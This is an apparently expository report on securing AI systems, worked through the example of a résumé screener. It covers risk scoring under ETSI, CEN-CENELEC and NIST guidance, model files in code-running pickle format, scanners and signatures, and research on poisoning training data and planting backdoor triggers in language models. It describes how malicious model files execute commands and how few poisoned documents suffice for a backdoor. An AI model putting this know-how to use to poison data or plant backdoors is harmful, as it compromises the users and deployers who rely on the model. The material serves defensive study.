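It helps to work out where the decision changes. The firm treats a risk when

likelihood ≥ threshold ÷ severity,

which here is 8 ÷ 4 = 2. The engineers needn't settle whether the likelihood is 2, 3 or 4, because all three lead to treatment. They only have to ask whether they are confident enough to defend a 1. On the evidence they have, I'd expect most careful engineers to say no.

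The score after treatment also depends on guesses. If the firm restricts access to the records, it still has to estimate how far the likelihood falls, and with a severity of 4, the score drops below the threshold only if the likelihood is 1. Reducing the severity is more dependable. If recruiters read every application that the screener ranks low, a biased update does less damage, and at a severity of 1 the score can't exceed 5 at any likelihood. This works only if the recruiters don't simply follow the ranking. ETSI therefore requires anyone who controls a risk through human oversight to build, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight effective.

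### The dispute over unknown likelihoods

Critics of this kind of scoring can cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has given up on estimating how likely attacks are. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is non-binding guidance for manufacturers. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, quotes the agency as writing that it is "not possible to assess and quantify the likelihood of an incident occurring" from historical data or modelling. An earlier edition, quoted by the device-security company MedCrypt, tells assessors to focus on exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness. MedCrypt adds that manufacturers can no longer dismiss a weakness by asking why anyone would want to hack the device.

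The problem is at least as bad for learned models, because a poisoned model may show no sign of it. Suppose the firm has 30 employers as customers and has noticed no poisoning in a year. Let p be the yearly chance that someone poisons a given employer's records, and d the chance that the firm notices when this happens. If the cases are independent, the chance of a year with nothing noticed is

(1 − pd)³⁰,

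which stays above 5% until pd reaches about 0.095. If the firm notices every case, its clean year is therefore good evidence that p is below roughly 10%. If it notices one case in ten, a p as high as 95% would still be consistent with what it saw. The same clean year could support a likelihood of 1 or of 5, depending on a detection rate that the firm doesn't know either.

A second objection is that the provider estimates the likelihood, chooses the threshold and pays for the measures, so a low estimate saves it money. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18228 requires providers to establish objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but does not specify acceptable levels. NIST's guidance is looser still, since organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as apply to them. With this much freedom, a firm could describe almost any weak measure as "appropriate".

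One answer is to require documentation. CEN and CENELEC devote a clause of prEN 18282 to it, with separate headings for circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, and measures and testing. ETSI requires deployers that use a poorly documented or poorly secured model to justify the choice in writing (for example, there may have been no other supplier), carry out a risk assessment and have mitigating controls. If the engineer who chose 1 has to write down that only the employers' own staff can edit the records, an auditor can check that. But writing down a guess doesn't make it more accurate, and the documentation achieves little if nobody outside the firm reads it.

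Another answer is to assume the worst. AESIA recommends a rigorous threat model that covers all possible attack vectors, and the FDA's focus on exploitability suggests a similar approach. Exploitability has the advantage that the firm can investigate it, for instance by falsifying records in a copy of its data, retraining the model, and counting how many false records it takes to shift the scores. But if the firm assumed the worst about every risk, the assessment would no longer set priorities. With a likelihood of 5 for every risk in the register, the firm would have to treat everything with a severity of 2 or more, and measures against the flood of uploads would compete for money with measures against the poisoned records.

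Fixed minimum requirements remove the need for the estimate. ETSI requires developers, deployers and data custodians to check and sanitise data and inputs, and to do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. The screener's updates appear to fall under this provision, so a firm that follows the standard has to check its hiring outcomes even if it believes that poisoning is very unlikely. How thorough the checks should be remains in dispute. For the poisoning risk, fixed requirements are probably the most useful of the three answers because they rule out doing nothing. However, a fixed list can fall behind new attacks, and it places nearly the same burden on a low-risk film recommender as on a résumé screener.

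### Substitute measures

Techniques for securing AI are still evolving and are not equally mature or available for every type of system. CEN and CENELEC therefore let a provider replace a measure that is "not reasonably attainable" with another. The screener's firm, for example, can't inspect the web text its supplier used to train the language model. The firm might instead test the model for suspicious behaviour and restrict what it can do, but would have to justify this choice in its technical documentation.

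The wording seems aimed at techniques that don't exist or don't yet work for a given system, and a firm that merely found one expensive would have a weaker case. The draft also refers to mitigation "in line with the state of the art". In the companion draft, CEN-CENELEC define that phrase as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, which does not necessarily include the latest experimental research. A provider would therefore struggle to justify omitting a widely used check, but it shouldn't have to adopt a defence that has appeared in only one research paper.

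An employer may never see the justification. CEN-CENELEC distinguish technical documentation from the accompanying documentation that users receive with the system. Unless the firm also mentions the substitution in its instructions, the employer could assume the usual measure is in place.

### Accepting residual risk and telling the deployer

Under prEN 18228, once the provider has put its measures in place, it evaluates whether the residual risk is acceptable, first for individual risks and then for the system as a whole. The second evaluation matters because risks that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. For example, if four independent risks each have a 10% chance of causing an incident in a year, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

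ETSI warns that AI systems will still carry "a higher level of risk" even with controls in place. When a developer reports a threat that it can't resolve, the deployer has to pass the information on to end-users. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that the message describe the risks and their potential impacts in detail and suggest what to do about them. ETSI defines end-users as employees and consumers who use a system. That clearly includes the recruiter, but it may not include an applicant who has only uploaded a file. The applicant has the most to lose from a distorted summary, yet might never get the warning.

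AESIA advises providers to list in a system's instructions the threats and vulnerabilities inherent in its use. It also suggests a window asking users to confirm that they have read the security advice, though many recruiters would probably click through without reading it. How much the deployer must do depends on who runs the system. If the firm hosts the screener as an online service, AESIA makes the firm responsible for all the security measures in its guide. If an employer installs the screener on its own machines, the firm has to supply instructions for protecting it there, and the installation process should ensure that the employer takes them into account.

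The assumptions behind the firm's scores may be the most useful information it can give employers. Suppose it accepted the poisoning risk because it assumed that only an employer's own staff can edit the hiring records. If the firm tells employers this, one that lets recruitment agencies enter outcomes directly will know that the estimate doesn't apply to it, and that it needs to restrict the agencies' access or ask for a new assessment.

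## How does secure software development apply to training a model?

Developers make many of the decisions that affect the résumé screener's security while they write its code and train its model, before any employer uses it. For the code, they can follow a routine that software firms have used for years. A colleague reads each proposed change before anyone accepts it. A build server then turns the accepted source code into the program that customers run, so nobody assembles a release on a laptop. The firm also lists the libraries in each program, with their versions, so that when someone finds a flaw in a library, the firm can look up which products contain that library.

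This routine works because the source code determines what the program does, and the build only translates it. When developers train a model, they can read the training script, perhaps a few hundred lines that load data and adjust the weights. But the same script that trains a fair model for screening job applicants will train a biased one if someone falsifies the hiring records.

NIST's general guidance on secure software development is its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) add recommendations for AI to version 1.1 of that framework in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A). The document covers collecting data, training, fine-tuning and building a model into other software, but not running the finished system. They describe it as a starting point for a risk-based approach and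 give each task a high, medium or low priority. In December 2025, NIST released a draft successor to the general framework, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), which adds practices for continuous improvement and reliable updates. NIST planned to finish it by 31 March 2026.

### Separate environments and least privilege

ETSI requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and for tuning models, with technical controls that keep them separate and enforce least privilege. Non-public training data may exist only in the training and development environments. The screener's firm therefore can't keep past applications on the servers that score new ones, and an attacker who breaks in through the upload page won't find the files there.

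The rule is hard to apply to the screener because the screener's updates depend on hiring outcomes from employers who use the live service, so some data has to cross the boundary twice a year. One solution is a holding area where employers' systems can add records but not read or change anything. A job in the training environment then collects the records and checks them before use.

Booth and colleagues recommend storing the weights apart from the training data and allowing only indirect access to the weights. An engineer could then send a résumé to the model and read its score, but couldn't open or copy the file that holds the weights. They also suggest that organisations consider preventing all human access to weights. Some developers train with a *reward model*, a second model that grades the first one's outputs. Booth and colleagues recommend storing it separately, because someone who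 altered it could change what the main model learns without touching the training examples.

Automated pipelines need access limits as much as people do. If one account can read the hiring records, write new weights and publish them to employers, an attacker who steals its password controls the whole product. The firm can have one job read approved data and write a candidate model, and a separate job publish the model only after a person approves it. Booth and colleagues add continuous monitoring of training activity and of changes to the model registry, where a firm stores its finished models. In its overlay outline, NIST expects permissions to change over the life cycle. The fine-tuning job, for example, needs access to hiring records only on the few days a year when it runs.

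### Recorded configurations and version control

Control CM-02, "Baseline Configuration", asks an organisation to keep an agreed record of how a system is set up, so that people can spot departures from it. In the outline, NIST extends the record to machine-learning libraries, model architectures, computing environments, and the settings of data pipelines. The reason is easier to see if one fine-tuning run is written as a function:

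w₁ = T(w₀, D, C, s, E)

Here w₀ stands for the weights of the supplier's model, D for the fine-tuning data, C for the code, s for the settings (including the starting value for any random choices) and E for the libraries and hardware. The result, w₁, is the new set of weights. If the firm doesn't record all five inputs, its engineers may be unable to explain why the September screener ranks people differently from the March one.

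NIST warns under a related control, CM-04, that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. In ordinary software, a reviewer can usually work out what a small edit does, even when its effect is large. This is harder with training settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights. If someone deletes one zero, changing the rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001, even an expert would have to run the training to find out how the scores change.

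ETSI requires developers, deployers and data custodians to have processes and tools for version control of their assets. The usual tools compare two versions of a text file line by line, which suits code and prompts. A new scoring prompt can change the results as much as a new round of fine-tuning, so it makes sense to review both in the same way. Line-by-line comparison is less useful for weights, because fine-tuning may change billions of numbers slightly and a reviewer would learn nothing from a list of the differences. Developers can instead store the weights separately and put a hash of the file under version control. The hash identifies which weights they used but doesn't show what changed.

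Booth and colleagues write that ordinary practices for versioning and reproducibility suit the source code that defines a model's architecture. But they acknowledge that the final weights exist only after training, and that developers can't track every aspect of how they collected and processed the data. They advise organisations to apply secure practices where they can and to document which parts remain uncovered. For the screener, the firm could record its own fine-tuning in full and state that it doesn't know exactly how the supplier trained the original model.

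### Model files that run code

An acquired model can harm the firm before it scores any résumés. Software saves a model by converting objects in memory into a file, and it rebuilds those objects when somebody loads the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of file format. Data-based formats, such as Safetensors and GGUF, hold only predefined kinds of content, while code-based formats also hold instructions for rebuilding objects. The best-known code-based format is *pickle*, from the programming language Python.

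When a user loads a pickle file, Python carries out the instructions in it. Most instructions build harmless data such as lists and numbers, but one kind imports a function by name, and another runs a function with given arguments. A legitimate file uses these two kinds to rebuild part of a model. An attacker can use them to import the function that sends commands to the operating system and run it with a command of their choice. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives an example in which the attacker's command deletes all the files on the user's machine.

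A data-based format blocks this route, but Booth and colleagues only suggest that developers "consider" secure formats, and they make this a low priority. That seems too low for a precaution that often takes little effort, though they do give high priority to scanning and testing acquired models.

Switching formats doesn't remove every danger. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that a file containing only weights still needs separate code for the model's architecture and for preparing its inputs. They also describe a flaw in Keras, a popular machine-learning library, that was disclosed in early 2025. It let attackers run code from a supposedly safe file format, even with the library's safe mode switched on. One scanning company wrote rules to detect the attack after the disclosure, but weeks later other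 scanners on the same model-sharing site still missed it.

### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing even one weight in a model gives a different result. The firm computes the hash of the model it downloaded and compares it with the hash its supplier published. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for the components they share. A match shows that the two files are the same. But if the supplier publishes the hash on the download page, an intruder who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too.

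A digital signature deals with this by adding a pair of keys. The supplier keeps one private and computes

σ = Sign(private key, H(m)),

and anyone with the public key can check that σ belongs to that hash. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. The firm still has to obtain the public key from somewhere it trusts. Booth and colleagues recommend hashes or signatures for a model, its components and its documentation, and signatures for later changes to the model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing specification in 2025. Under it, the publisher signs a list of hashes for all the files in a model, which prevents an attacker from combining genuine weights with an altered configuration file.

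A bill of materials lists what a product contains. For ordinary software that mostly means libraries, but for the screener it would also include the supplier's model, the fine-tuning datasets and the software that trained it. Two existing formats can hold these entries. CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX has had separate profiles for AI and datasets since version 3.0 in 2024. If the supplier reports a poisoned model, the firm can search its bills of materials for every product built on it. The search can miss products whose entries are incomplete, and neither format can show whether the person who filled it in left something out.

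### Checking one downloaded model

Suppose the firm wants to replace the screener's underlying language model with a newer one from a public site. Booth and colleagues recommend verifying the integrity, provenance and security of such a model before using it, and ETSI requires a risk assessment that covers AI-specific risks for any external component. A reasonable sequence of checks would be:

| Step | What the firm then knows | What it still doesn't know |
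|---|---|---|
| Read the documentation and bill of materials | What the supplier claims about the model's origin and contents | Whether the claims are true or complete |
| Compare the hash with one from a separate source | The download matches the file that the supplier described | Whether that file was safe to begin with |
| Verify the signature | Someone with the supplier's private key signed the file | Whether a thief has the key, and how the supplier trained the model |
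| Check the file format and scan the file | The scanner found no instructions that it treats as dangerous | Whether it missed any; whether the weights hold a backdoor |
| Load the model on an isolated machine and log what it does | It did nothing suspicious during that test | Whether it would do something later or on another machine |
| Re-run the supplier's evaluations and add tests on résumés | It performs roughly as claimed on those inputs | How it handles other inputs, including any secret trigger |
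| Save the approved file and its hash in the registry | Exactly which file all later fine-tuning starts from | Whether somebody will find a flaw in it next month |

The checks that only read the file come first because a pickle file can run malicious code as soon as someone loads it. Converting a pickle file to Safetensors usually requires loading it, so the firm should do that on the isolated machine too. A restricted loader, which runs only functions on an approved list, offers more protection but rejects some harmless files. Qin and colleagues report that one such tool, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

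### Unsafe files on public repositories

Digregorio and colleagues measured how often models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, attack the computer that loads them. They searched for repositories that matched the keywords of two machine-learning libraries, PyTorch and Keras, and were last updated in 2025. After leaving out files larger than 16 GiB, they had 40,162 repositories with 88,789 model files. They also excluded files that needed extra software to run, which left 77,974 files.

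They then loaded each file and recorded its *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. Loading a model normally involves only a narrow range of these calls. The team had worked out that range from 600 harmless models of their own and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and they flagged any file that made calls outside it. They also switched off the libraries' built-in protections, which could have blocked an attack before the tracing tool recorded it.

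The tool flagged 23 files, about one in 3,400, and the team confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. Some ran operating-system commands, and others opened a connection that would let an attacker control the machine remotely. This rate is not an estimate for the whole site, because the team tested only loading and did not inspect the unflagged files by hand. They would have missed an attack that waited until a user asked for a prediction.

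Files that could carry an attack are much more common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories from NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI. According to *PickleBall* (2025), which describes the restricted loader, monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising, and developers who switch to Safetensors often leave the old pickle file in place.

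Scanner warnings are a poor guide to which of these files are dangerous. Hugging Face's own scan labelled 21 of the files that Qin and colleagues studied "unsafe", but the team counted all 21 as false alarms in its comparison of scanners. In the same comparison, PickleScan, the tool that Hugging Face uses for pickle files, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25%. If a scanner with that error rate caught all 23 malicious files in Digregorio's sample, it would also flag about 19,600 harmless ones, so a reviewer would look at about 850 warnings for each attack. This is a rough illustration, since not all of those files use pickle, but it helps explain why a developer might ignore a warning.

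Qin and colleagues built a scanner that also considers how a file uses each imported function. On their own test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it caught every malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the reviewer in the example would look at about 25 warnings per attack. But attackers will adapt to any scanner whose rules they can study, and a team that designs both the scanner and its test may overlook the same tricks in both.

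Researchers also disagree about what counts as malicious. When Digregorio and colleagues reused an earlier dataset with 80 malicious files, they reclassified 21 of them as harmless. Eighteen of those did little more than print a message.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied what developers do with models that a scanner has flagged. Of 16,977 flagged models, they found 3,757 named in public code on GitHub. The most frequently named was a test model that Hugging Face made. Another, a text sentiment classifier, appeared in 449 code repositories. People had fine-tuned it into 24 further models, only four of which had moved to Safetensors.

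Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files that used flagged models and found no recurring pattern of code that verified a model's provenance. Their method returned only the most common patterns, so they could have missed a few careful developers, and a firm might check its models by hand before writing any code. Still, the result suggests that the checks in the table are far from routine. Some developers had set the "trust_remote_code" option, which lets a model's repository supply code that runs during loading.

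Reporting malicious files can get them removed. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes four malicious models that its authors reported to Hugging Face. Within two days, the site removed one that contained a remote-control program. Removal helps later users more than it helps people who have already downloaded the model.

### What reviewers, rebuilds and signatures can miss

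All these counts concern attacks on the computer that loads a model. A backdoor in the weights is harder to find, because the file can be in a safe format, have a valid signature and cause no unusual system calls. If someone at the supplier had trained the model to reward a secret phrase, the supplier could sign the model without knowing about the backdoor, and the signature would pass the firm's check.

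Code review won't reveal the phrase either. Booth and colleagues put their recommendation to scan models for backdoors under a practice called "Review and/or Analyze Human-Readable Code", but a model's weights aren't human-readable. Booth and colleagues don't describe how to do the scan, and they note that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly.

Ordinary software has another safeguard, the *reproducible build*. Several people compile the same source code independently and compare hashes. If the hashes match, none of the build machines has slipped in a change of its own (unless they all made the same one). This rarely works for training, partly because of how computers round numbers. In common computer arithmetic,

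(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs, which slightly changes the sum. These differences affect every later step of training. Two runs with the same data and settings can therefore produce different weights and different hashes even if nobody has tampered with them, so a mismatch is not a sign of tampering. Developers can force a fixed order for many operations, but this usually slows training, and the result may still change on different hardware. Cost is another obstacle, since the screener's firm could afford to repeat its own fine-tuning but not the supplier's original training.

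A signed training record is a partial substitute. The training platform automatically records the hashes of the starting model, data, code, settings and resulting weights, and signs the list with a key that the engineers can't use. Booth and colleagues recommend setting up development tools to produce such evidence. They give signed statements about training data as an example. If an employee later swaps the weights, the new file won't match the record. But if a recruitment agency falsified the hiring outcomes before the platform hashed them, the record would be accurate and the model would still be biased. An outsider also has to trust the platform, unless the developer saved intermediate weights. An auditor could then repeat a short stretch of the training and check that the result is close to the saved weights.

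Re-running evaluations on an acquired model, as ETSI requires, tests the model's behaviour directly. It can expose an exaggerated claim or a mix-up between versions without relying on the supplier's honesty. However, ETSI doesn't specify which evaluations to run, and a supplier's general language tests may not cover résumés, so the firm also needs its own tests.

Even a large set of tests is unlikely to include a secret trigger. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are 30,000³, or 27 trillion, possible three-word phrases. If the firm tests 10,000 résumés of 500 words each, it covers at most about 5 million of those phrases, so a trigger chosen at random has about a one in 5 million chance of appearing in the tests. Testers who search deliberately can improve on those odds, but a clean result still wouldn't prove that the model has no backdoor.

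## Can the integrity of training data be assured?

An engineer who claims that the résumé screener's training data have integrity could mean that the data are *unaltered*, meaning nobody has changed them since the firm recorded them, or that they are *sound*, meaning they were accurate and free of malicious content when they arrived. Hashes and access control only help to show that data are unaltered, so they protect a false record of a hiring outcome as well as a true one.

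### What ETSI and the security agencies ask for

ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data to remove "errors, inconsistencies and malicious content", so its requirement to sanitise data concerns whether the data is sound. How much an organisation must do depends on its access to the data. The screener's firm can inspect every hiring record used for fine-tuning, but not the web text used to train its supplier's language model. Its own checks can therefore cover only the fine-tuning data, and it has to repeat them for each update. ETSI doesn't specify which checks to run or how much malicious content they should find.

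For public data, ETSI relies on records of where the data came from, though recording the address and collection date of each page is optional. Developers also have to document how they obtained the data and use them in the model. ETSI recommends listing feedback from people or from the running system as a data source. For the screener, this feedback is the hiring outcomes.

More detailed advice comes from *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. To keep data unaltered, the agencies recommend digital signatures on the original dataset and every revision, and a database that accepts new entries but never overwrites old ones. A developer should check the database's certificate before each training run and abort it if the check fails.

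To keep training data sound, the agencies recommend filtering it for anomalies and sanitising it again before any process that adjusts the model's weights. They say user feedback should get the same protection as the original training data. They also say buyers of datasets and models should consider requiring formal certification that the supplier's systems contain no known compromised data. However, a supplier that has never checked for compromised data could honestly provide this certification. The agencies concede that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data, and call the task "a best-effort endeavor".

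### Datasets that change after someone lists them

Researchers showed in 2023 that an outsider could cheaply tamper with some of the largest public datasets. Captioned-image datasets such as LAION consist of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images separately. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images to later users, an attack called split-view poisoning. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, about $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 images.

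Hashes work well here. The curator publishes a hash of each image along with its address, and users discard any download that doesn't match. They also lose images that the owner has only resized, but this hardly matters in a collection of that size.

Wikipedia was vulnerable in a different way because it publishes snapshots of its articles at known times. Someone could edit a page shortly before a snapshot and leave volunteers no time to undo the change. NSA and its partners cite an estimate that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A hash would not have helped, because it would have matched the poisoned snapshot. The agencies instead suggest taking snapshots in random order, or freezing edits until somebody has reviewed them.

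Pages crawled from the open web lack two safeguards: a trusted curator and an earlier version that a developer could compare them with.

### Tracing a report of poisoned data

Source records help when somebody reports a problem. Suppose a careers website discovers that an intruder's changes to one of its pages were live from 3 to 20 March. The language model's supplier searches its records for the page's address. If the address isn't there, the supplier can probably rule the page out. A copy that its crawler fetched on 10 February would be clean, but one fetched on 14 March would be poisoned. Without the fetch date, the supplier couldn't tell which version it had.

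The supplier then has to find out which models it trained on that copy, so ETSI's requirement to document how developers use the data matters as much as the address. The supplier should also search for the altered text itself, since other sites may have copied the page. If a model was trained on the altered text, removing its effects is a separate and harder problem.

One reason to recommend recording the address and date, rather than require it, is that a developer who buys a ready-made dataset may never receive the addresses. The records also help only after somebody has noticed the poisoning and reported it. Storage space is a weaker reason, because at 100 bytes per entry, records for a billion pages would take up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

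### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration that included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

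The team trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, and also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

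The team measured success by *perplexity*, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. They counted a backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The team estimated that tampering with 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset. That is more than 1,600 times the share poisoned in the largest model.

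The 250 result is less general than it seems. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the team didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean data slowly weakened it. The team also added the poisoned text directly to the datasets, so the study doesn't show how much of an attacker's text would get past a developer's ordinary filters.

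Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that missing step. They simulated comments that strangers leave on other people's web pages, so as not to harm real sites. Of the crawled pages they sampled, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters that developers use to remove low-quality pages:

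0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

An attacker's text could reach the training data through about 0.13% of crawled pages. That is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the training dataset whose filters the team used. The 0.13% figure is an upper limit for one route of attack, since nobody could post on all of those pages.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more harmful behaviour and included the later training. Its models act as agents that type commands on a user's computer, and the backdoor makes the agent produce a command the attacker chose. When the trigger was a kind of text that could occur naturally, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so on 13.1%. The later training used only clean data but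 didn't remove the backdoor.

However, the attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training data. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts. So although 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, they may be far too few for a dependable attack on an agent.

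The two teams' findings on model size also differ. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, whereas Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over another, found that larger models kept less of it after instruction training. The teams studied different behaviours and used different training methods, and none of their models had more than 4 billion weights, so I wouldn't extrapolate either trend to the largest commercial models.

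For some kinds of poison the percentage does matter. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden liking for a particular person, country or religion. Their attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked at general damage to a model's quality and found that it roughly followed

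Δ ≈ C·εᵃ,

where ε is the share of corrupted text, Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are constants fitted to the results.

One of NSA's suggestions is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. This could work against poison that lowers general quality, but it looks unreliable against a simple backdoor. In the 2025 study, the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest model and still learned the backdoor.

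### The chance of finding poison by inspection

Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and inspectors read a million chosen at random. Each poisoned document has a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22,

or about 22%. At a minute per document, the reading would take one person at least eight years. For a 95% chance, the inspectors would need to read about 12 million documents. Even then they would typically find three of the 250, and only if they recognised the poison when they saw it.

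Automatic filters can check every document, but when few documents are poisoned, nearly all the alarms are false, as with the scanners for model files. A filter that flags 5% of clean documents would raise 50 million false alarms across the billion documents, or about 200,000 for each poisoned one. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem for document collections that a model searches while running, and recommends its own detector only as a first screening step.

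A developer with a billion documents doesn't have to review the 50 million that the filter flags, though. It can delete them all and lose little. The protection then depends on how much poison the filter misses. In the 2025 study, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, so a filter that removed 60% of the poison might have been enough. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant more. If 2,500 poisoned documents enter the dataset, the filter has to remove 96% of them to leave only 100.

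### Anomaly filters and influence estimates

An anomaly filter removes examples that look unusual. A common version scores each text by its perplexity and discards those with the highest scores, because an odd trigger phrase should make a text harder to predict. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that a filter allowed to wrongly flag up to 5% of clean examples caught 2.8% of the poison in one set of exam-style questions, and none of the poison with another type of trigger. Flagging examples at random would have caught about 5%. The poisoned texts were easier to predict than the clean ones, so the filter tended to keep them. Discarding the lowest scores instead might have worked in this case, but a defender wouldn't know that in advance.

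More elaborate filters also did poorly in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), which describes poisoned examples that resemble ordinary public contributions. The paper tested three anomaly detectors in several configurations, plus a language model that judged each example. The best of the ten set-ups caught 40% of the poisoned examples, and five caught none.

Influence estimates look at what an example does to the model. Suppose the firm gives training record i a little extra weight, ε. The record's influence is

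influence(i) = dL/dε,

where L is the trained model's error on a set of trusted applications. A large positive value means that the record makes the model worse on the trusted set. Retraining once for every record would cost too much, so engineers estimate the value from *gradients*, which show how a small change in each weight would alter the error on one example.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies this to models that summarise text, with 1,000 clean documents as the trusted set. The 20% of examples with the highest influence scores included between 87% and 89% of the poisoned ones, and the top 10% included between 71% and 73%. If the screener's firm had 20,000 records, 100 of them poisoned, and got similar results, its staff would have to check 4,000 records and would still miss about a dozen poisoned ones. The method may also be weaker against backdoors. Trusted applications don't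 contain the trigger, so a record that only teaches the model to react to the trigger might barely affect the model's error on them.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid the need for a trusted set. They break each example's gradient into its 16 strongest directions and calculate

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ ÷ log 16,

where pⱼ is direction j's share of the total strength. H is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all are equally strong. Their explanation is that clean examples mostly reinforce what the model already does, while a poisoned example also has to teach the link between trigger and response, which spreads its gradient over more directions.

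In the main tests, on question-answering data that was 10% poisoned, the method found every poisoned example from four known types of attack. It also raised many false alarms. On one of the four datasets, the published scores imply that only 54% to 58% of the flagged examples were poisoned. The method takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so the screener's firm could scan 20,000 records in under 20 minutes. But every poisoned answer in these tests ended with the same kind of malicious link. A false hiring outcome has no such distinctive feature, so it isn't clear that its gradient would stand out.

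Draganov and colleagues give more reason for caution, because their poison survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model reworded every example. A language-model judge also didn't reliably stop the attack, even when told exactly how it worked. In most of these tests, the attacker supplied the entire dataset, which is far more control than an agency would have over the screener. The team recommends combining provenance records with audits of the finished model.

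### Hiring outcomes as training data

People could read the screener's 20,000 fine-tuning records in about 330 hours, at a minute each, but this wouldn't reveal much because a falsified record contains a real person's résumé and one wrong entry. Source records would show which employer sent the outcome, who entered it and when, but not whether it was true.

To check that, the firm needs evidence from another source. If payroll data show that a driver left after three weeks, a record that lists him as a successful hire is suspect. NSA and its partners recommend this kind of cross-verification. For web data, they also suggest trusting an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many different sites. The firm can't do that, because usually only one employer knows how a new driver performed.

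It can also compare agencies with their own past. Suppose 60% of an agency's candidates normally succeed, and it places 40 people before the next update. The expected number of successes is 24, with a standard deviation of

√(40 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 3.1.

If the records show 36 successes, that is almost four standard deviations too many, and the firm should hold them back and ask questions. If the agency falsifies only four outcomes, the records will show about 28 successes, and an honest agency would do at least that well about one time in eight. At four false records per update and two updates a year, the agency could add 40 in five years without attracting attention. NSA and its partners advise that abrupt changes suggest an attack and gradual ones suggest drift, but an agency that falsified a few records at a time would cause gradual changes that look like drift.

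It is uncertain whether 40 false records would change the scores. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. An agency that wants its candidates to rank higher has a different aim, but if its name appears on every résumé it sends, the name could work much like a trigger.

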